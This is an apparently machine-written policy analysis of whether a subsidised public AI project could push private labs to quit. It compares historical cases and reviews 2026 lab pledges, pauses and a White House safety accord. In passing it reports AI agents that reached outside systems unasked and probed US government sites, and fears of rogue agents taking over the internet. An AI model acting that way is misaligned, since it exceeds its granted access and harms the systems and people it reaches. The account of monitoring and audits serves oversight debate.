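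Boeing stayed in the market because it could still make money in second place. Airlines wanted two suppliers to bargain with, and neither Boeing nor Airbus could quickly build enough aircraft for everyone. Boeing also had a large defence business and government help of its own. The United States and the European Union each won a case against the other at the World Trade Organization over aircraft subsidies. In 2019 arbitrators allowed the United States to impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, and in 2020 they allowed Europe to retaliate against about $4 billion of American goods. A subsidised AI company could provoke a similar dispute if it took business from American labs.

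Airbus is an encouraging precedent for the public AI company that Tan and colleagues want to model on it, since they want customers and don't need OpenAI to stop competing. It is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that long-term subsidies will end a race, because Boeing and Airbus are still competing after more than 50 years.

### The Space Shuttle and private rockets

A low public price can discourage private investment even when the public product isn't especially good. NASA planned the Space Shuttle as a reusable vehicle that would fly often and replace most existing American rockets. It could do things no rocket could, such as carry a crew to repair a satellite and return it to Earth. But most commercial customers only wanted to put a communications satellite into orbit, which an ordinary rocket could do.

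*More, Better, Cheaper*, a chapter from a NASA book, promised that the Space Shuttle would launch satellites for one-third to two-thirds of the price of a launch on a Delta, Atlas-Centaur or Titan rocket. NASA set its prices to recover operating costs and the investment in the fleet and ground facilities over 12 years, but left out the original research and development. Resources' *Space Transportation Policy* puts the cost of that research and development at $22 billion, including interest.

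Even on those terms, the prices were too low. In early 1985 the price of a shuttle launch was $38 million plus fees. Each additional flight in 1989 would cost an estimated $42 million to operate, and a price that also covered an orbiter for commercial and foreign customers would be $76 million. If shuttle launches had been priced at $42 million, American rockets would probably have disappeared from the commercial market.

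A contributor quoted in L5 News (1985), a magazine for supporters of space settlement, explained how charging customers only the cost of one extra Shuttle flight could drive out a more efficient company. In an invented example, the full cost of a launch is $60 million on a private rocket and $100 million on the Shuttle, but one extra Shuttle flight adds only $42 million. If NASA charges $42 million, the private company loses every customer, although its service costs society less. The contributor estimated that $100 million would be enough to found a credible launch company.

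Investors seem to have feared competing with subsidised government launches. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Should Give a Green Light to Private Space Launchers* calls this fear the principal obstacle to raising money for private launches. Another Heritage paper, *Government Obstacles to the Commercial Use of Space*, mentions reports that NASA had tried to dissuade its contractors from marketing rival launch systems. Heritage campaigns for private enterprise, so it had a reason to blame NASA. Rockets were also difficult to build, and Europe's Ariane, itself government-backed, was competing for the same satellites.

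Meanwhile, the government was trying to encourage private rocket companies even though its own prices discouraged them. Copulos (1984) recounts in *The Perils of a NASA Space Monopoly* that President Reagan ordered the Department of Transportation to promote private rockets in February 1984. Such an order was of little use to investors as long as NASA could undercut any company they backed.

The Shuttle didn't fly often or cheaply. Only about half its launches were on time, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. The Challenger disaster of January 1986 killed seven astronauts and left three orbiters. Heritage counted 43 commercial and foreign satellites waiting for a launch at one point that year. In August, Reagan took most commercial satellites off the Shuttle. The rule is now in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, with exceptions for payloads that need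 the Shuttle's special abilities or matter for national security or foreign policy.

Private launches took time to recover. *Setting Space Transportation Policy for the 1990s* (1986), a Congressional Budget Office report, estimated that new rockets would take 24 to 36 months to produce. Government orders helped the manufacturers restart, and the planned purchase of Titan IV rockets rose from 10 to 23. In August 1989 a Delta rocket made the first orbital launch under an American commercial licence.

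The Shuttle won customers and kept private competitors out, but only while the government was willing to subsidise it. When it failed, the country had few alternatives. A public AI project that drove away private investment and then had to shut down its model for safety reasons could leave its users in a similar position. The private launch industry came back within about three years of the change in policy, so labs that left because of subsidised prices might also return if the subsidies ended.

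### Intelsat and private satellites

Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's plan, owed its position mainly to agreements between governments. In July 1962, before Intelsat existed, the private telephone company AT&T launched Telstar, the satellite that relayed the first live television across the Atlantic. The next month Congress passed a law creating a separate company, COMSAT, to develop international satellite communications for the United States. AT&T became a large shareholder in COMSAT instead of building its own international network.

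The United States and its partners set up Intelsat in August 1964, with COMSAT as the American participant. Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, began commercial service across the Atlantic in 1965. Intelsat had an early lead in capability, but it was also protected from competition. Under the agreement that took effect in 1973, members had to consult Intelsat before using a separate international satellite system, partly to avoid significant economic harm to Intelsat. In many countries the national telephone monopoly was both a part-owner of Intelsat and its main customer, so it had little reason to help a competitor.

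The challenge to Intelsat came from a dissatisfied customer, René Anselmo, who ran a Spanish-language television network in the United States and had trouble getting satellite transmission at a reasonable price. He founded PanAmSat in 1984 with his own money. That November President Reagan declared that separate international systems were in the national interest. American regulators then began to approve them, but at first barred the new companies from ordinary telephone service, which provided most of Intelsat's income.

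PanAmSat's first satellite, launched on an Ariane rocket in June 1988, was the first privately owned international communications satellite. Its technology wasn't superior to Intelsat's. The manufacturer had built the satellite for another company, and PanAmSat's founder, Rene Anselmo, bought it before launch. He needed permission to operate and customers who wanted a cheaper or more convenient service.

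Governments gradually opened the rest of the market, and in 2001 Intelsat became a private company. It bought PanAmSat in 2006 and now belongs to another former rival, SES. Intelsat had kept a large share of international traffic for about two decades, but most potential rivals never had the chance to compete, so its share is weak evidence of whether it could have won in an open market.

MacAskill's plan also relies on a ban within the member countries, so Intelsat is a reasonable model for that part. But the plan might share Intelsat's weakness. The United States, the leading member, did more than any other member to end Intelsat's protected position once influential Americans thought competition would serve them better. A monopoly on AGI would be far more valuable than one on satellite links, so members would have stronger reasons both to defend it and to break away.

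### The five cases compared

| Case | Who led in capability | Who won the users | Did private rivals quit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome | Roughly level in 2001; public project ahead by 2003 | Mostly the public project, though drug companies also paid Celera | Celera left sequencing and data sales for drug discovery |
| Weather | ECMWF for decades, then Google on most measures | ECMWF | No; they entered late and stayed |
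| Airliners | Boeing at first, then roughly level | About half each | Lockheed left and McDonnell Douglas merged; Boeing stayed |
| Space Shuttle | Shuttle for crewed work; no clear lead for ordinary satellites | Shuttle and Ariane until 1986 | Few started until policy changed |
| Intelsat | Intelsat in the early years | Intelsat until governments allowed competition | Most never had permission to enter |

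None of these public projects drove out its strongest private rival simply by having the better product. The Shuttle and Intelsat mainly kept new companies from entering, which is easier than making an established company leave. An investor who hasn't yet paid for a rocket loses nothing by giving up, while OpenAI and Anthropic already have models, customers and computing contracts. The companies that did leave had other business to pursue, since Celera could use its data to look for drugs and Lockheed was a large defence contractor. A lab whose whole purpose is to reach AGI first may see no comparable alternative.

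Frontier AI differs from all five in its pace. Airbus took about 30 years to win half its market, and ECMWF needed 26 months to put its own AI model into full operation. First place in general-purpose AI has recently changed hands about every eight weeks, so a public project that took two years to respond to a new method would miss several generations of models.

Frontier AI also requires much more money than genome sequencing did. *Challenges, Solutions, and Quality Metrics of Personal Genome Assembly* describes the Human Genome Project as a $3 billion project. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about that much on research computing every eight weeks, before adjusting for inflation. Celera spent a total of $357 million on research in the three years to June 2001, which a government could have matched without much difficulty. A government today would need an unusually large budget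 just to keep up with one private lab.

In four of the five cases, the public side had a head start or legal protection. The Human Genome Project began eight years before Celera, ECMWF had decades of experience, Intelsat was protected by its agreement, and NASA could draw on the Apollo programme. A public AI project starting now would face several private companies already ahead of it, which makes Airbus the closest precedent. But Airbus could study an aircraft that would stay on the market for decades, while a new AI lab would have to catch up with models that their makers replace within months.

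The genome project also had a clear endpoint. Once the public laboratories had sequenced the genome and released the data, nobody could sell the same data for long. If a public AI project released an excellent model, its rivals could still build a better one, so the project would have to keep releasing new models for as long as they competed.

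## What labs have said and done about stopping

Celera gave up sequencing because drugs looked like a better business. AI labs have named other reasons they might stop, nearly all of which concern danger or the conduct of other labs. Only one promise, the oldest, committed a lab to give way because someone else was ahead. OpenAI has also twice halted some of its frontier training.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

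OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still a non-profit research group. In it, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The two sides would settle the details case by case, but the promise would typically take effect once the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

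OpenAI's Charter promises more than exit. A lab that exits can lease its chips to another private company, but the Charter commits OpenAI to helping the leading project.

It is unclear whether the promise still holds. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but the newer principles that the company published that April omit the promise. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. The campaign group Not For Private Gain compared the company's possible legal structures and found that the promise would have lapsed by default under one of them. It lists the promise, along with the rest of the Charter, as surviving under the restructuring that state attorneys general oversee. The promise therefore probably still exists on paper, but its absence from the newer principles suggests that OpenAI may not act on it.

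Sam Altman's view also seems to have changed. In April he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly, "for no one to have the ring." The Charter treats one careful leader as a reason to help, but on Altman's newer view, a single dominant project might itself be dangerous, even if governments ran it.

A public project could qualify, since the clause doesn't require the leader to be a company or a charity. But the Charter doesn't define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". MacAskill's international project, which would need a two-thirds vote to release a model, could reasonably be described as both. A crash programme to beat China would fit those terms less well, and OpenAI's researchers might refuse to help it.

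The two-year trigger is also hard to apply. Suppose a public project expects to reach AGI in 12 months and OpenAI expects to reach it in 18. The project meets the condition, but OpenAI could argue that the race is still open because it also expects to succeed within two years. This kind of overlap is likely, since a tenfold advantage in computing might give a project a lead of only six to eight months. If the project were secretive, OpenAI also couldn't tell how close it was to AGI.

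The Charter doesn't specify who would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, so in practice OpenAI would decide. A court would struggle to enforce a clause that uses "might" to describe a typical trigger. Keeping the promise would also put far more money at risk now than in 2018, when OpenAI had no shareholders. In September 2026 it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, as Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A government that wanted to rely on the clause would need to negotiate early over who would measure the project's progress and what OpenAI's investors would receive.

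### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic previously committed to pausing the training of its own powerful models if their capabilities went beyond what it could handle. This was the company's best-known promise, and it did not depend on whether a rival was ahead.

By June 2026 Anthropic was arguing against a pause by one lab alone. Quartz (2026) reports the company's view that such a pause would change who leads the field without giving the world a proper chance to deliberate. A credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each would also need to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

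A public project's lead would satisfy none of those conditions. If the project kept training, it would be one more lab that hadn't stopped, and Anthropic could cite it as a reason to continue. An offer from the project to stop too could help, because governments have inspection powers that companies lack.

Anthropic objects to a pause by one lab because another developer would take the lead, which matters most if that developer is less careful. The objection would be much weaker if the next in line were a public project that Anthropic trusted. It is hard to say whether Anthropic would ever trust one that much. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, notes that the company has gone back and forth on the value of slowing down alone.

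Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has focused on common rules, and in July 2026 he proposed a standards body to test frontier models from across the industry. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) reports that other AI leaders endorsed the idea. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as converging on similar proposals for regulation within five weeks. Such a body could delay a dangerous model, but it would give a lab with a safe model no reason to stop just because a competitor's model was better.

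In January, Hassabis and Amodei had also been open to a pause if all the other developers joined. One determined lab anywhere could prevent that condition from being met. The condition also makes no distinction between the leading lab and those behind it.

### The calls for pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reproduces the first day's list of 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total soon reached 1,224, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

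The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They also acknowledged that no single lab could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

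The employees' views could matter to a public project even if their employers' promises don't. A lab can't do frontier training without its senior researchers, and Axios reports that supporters of a slowdown include co-founders and chief scientists. Some of them might prefer to work for a leading public project that took safety seriously. But the statement doesn't commit anyone to leave a lab that refuses to slow down.

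Amodei went further on 12 September, when he published an essay calling for an immediate slowdown. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace frontier development, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", as Berkowitz reports.

Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops, without waiting for anyone else to act. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Every measure that would slow the work depended on others. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei wanted the leading labs to agree on limits to the rate of progress, with help from the United States and other democracies. He then described possible agreements with authoritarian governments. The easiest would ban a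 few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and the hardest would set a "speed limit" on AI systems that can improve themselves.

Amodei argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by moving from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared the idea to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The same reasoning applies to a public project that is six months ahead when everyone agrees to work at half speed. The private labs would then need 12 months to cover the same distance, so the speed limit would initially make the lead last longer. This gain would gradually shrink as the project's methods spread to the labs, unless the agreement slowed copying too.

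A limit of this kind suits whichever lab is ahead. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for concentrating economic and technological power in Anthropic. He may be wrong about Amodei's motives, but Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place on Epoch AI's index the following month. Their leaders' statements in September are therefore weak evidence of what they would accept if their labs were behind. Musk agreed when his lab was behind, but he also had a reason to please Anthropic, a large customer that rents his data centres.

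### OpenAI's two halts

OpenAI has twice halted training after incidents in which AI agents reached outside systems or acted in ways nobody had asked them to. The company described the first halt on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on its Astra model were still on hold when it published the account. Smaller training runs continued, partly to check that the new safeguards worked.

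OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might pose a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, had committed it to pausing development (Fortune, 2026). The company followed the policy and said that doing so greatly hindered its frontier research. Its new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use it checks.

This is the best evidence that a lab will keep a promise to stop, but the promise was easier to keep than the one in the Charter. OpenAI set the threshold, tested its own model and could start again once it was satisfied with the safeguards. Stepping aside for a public project would have no comparable endpoint. Most of the computing power that the Astra restrictions freed went to other models, so OpenAI kept doing a great deal of research during the pause.

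Anthropic didn't join in. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said its guardrails already prevented the kinds of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. Neither company had stopped, though both were holding back some models or releasing them to selected partners first.

OpenAI halted training of its newest models again on 25 September. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the company would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it expected to have to pause again as AI developed. The Chinese business newspaper 北京商报 (2026), in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, adds that the halt covered evaluations and some internal use of the models. OpenAI decided to abandon the affected training run and begin a new one with more safeguards. ChatGPT and the company's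 services for developers kept running throughout.

This second halt lasted about four weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on 24 October. OpenAI still shared first place that month, so a halt of this length didn't leave it hopelessly behind.

Anthropic may have slowed down too. 北京商报 reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers into security and reliability work, froze part of its training set-up and paused non-essential training. If the report is right, Anthropic was responding to incidents with its own models. The newspaper doesn't describe the slowdown as an agreement to match OpenAI.

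OpenAI's business hardly paused. On 29 September, four days into the second halt, the company launched many products, including a new personal assistant. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it kept seeking private funding. A temporary halt during which sales continue hurts a lab's business far less than exit, which would also threaten its future products.

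The motives for the halts are open to dispute. Siegler mentions that cynics suspect the labs wanted to shut out competitors or control their spending, or were running short of computing power. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, OpenAI stopped only after public incidents, which gives less reason to hope that a lab would give way because of a forecast about a rival.

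### The White House accord

The American government responded on 29 September, when President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord asks developers of frontier models to set up four layers of control but does not restrict the race itself. Mascellino (2026) describes the layers in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

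A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord does not limit how fast labs train models, so a lab could pass every audit and still train its next model as quickly as its chips allowed. The accord also creates no new legal requirements, although according to its text, laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

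The audits might still help verify a pause. Evaluators who already work inside a lab could probably tell whether it had begun a large training run, which is the kind of verification Anthropic asked for in June. But under the accord they only check safety controls, and every signatory is American. A public project could volunteer for the same audits, and good results would strengthen its claim to be the "safety-conscious" project that OpenAI once promised to assist.

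A few days earlier, Trump had agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, Condon reports. But he then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and he intended to keep it there.

### Discouragement or agreement

A government that wants private labs to exit can try to make racing look hopeless, or it can get everyone to accept the same limits through an agreement or a law. The public project matters most to the first approach, since the second could work without one.

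Discouragement requires no agreement, so it could reach a lab in a country that would never join a treaty. The government also wouldn't have to define which training runs are forbidden or catch violators. The effect might outlast that of a temporary pause, during which a lab keeps its researchers and chips ready. A lab that has given up and dispersed them would need years and a lot of money to return. Politicians who dislike regulation might accept a public project more readily than a law against private research.

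Some very rich companies already seem content to let others lead. Siegler notes that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon have both said so publicly. But they have settled for access to a leader they partly own, as both companies hold large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Both also still have teams trying to build frontier models.

OpenAI and Anthropic would be much harder to discourage than Microsoft or Amazon because they have no older business to fall back on. They also have far more money than the start-ups that quit over cost. No lab has yet faced a public project that was ahead of it, so how they would react is a guess. A public project would also have to race to build its lead and then keep racing until the others gave up. If the danger comes from speed, this approach would increase the danger for an unknown number of years before reducing it.

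The labs say they carry on because their rivals would carry on without them, and an agreement or a law addresses that reason directly. If every lab slows down, each can spend more on safety without losing its place. A law also binds a company that has changed its mind since making a promise, and it applies equally to a lab with $100 billion in the bank and one about to run out of money. In the models of mutual stopping, firms can hold back together if the danger is high enough and they can see and trust one another.

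An agreement could also slow labs down without forcing them to quit. Amodei's speed limit would let every lab keep its staff, customers and research programme, so the companies would have less reason to fight it than a ban. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, has asked for a national law that requires testing and lets the government block the most advanced models if they prove unsafe. This would be a modest start, but the government could enforce it now, without first spending hundreds of billions of dollars on its own lab.

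The difficulty is getting governments to act. ABC News lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. A law in one country would leave foreign labs free to continue, and an international agreement would need inspections that both China and the United States accepted. The labs risk little by supporting such an agreement as long as they don't expect it to happen, so their lobbying on an actual bill would be better evidence of what they want.

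A public project with a lead could make an agreement easier to reach by offering to slow down too. A lab that expected to lose might be glad to stop spending, but one that expected to overtake the project within a few months would probably refuse. The offer would therefore work best while the lead was large. A project whose government had ordered it to stay first no matter what couldn't make the offer.
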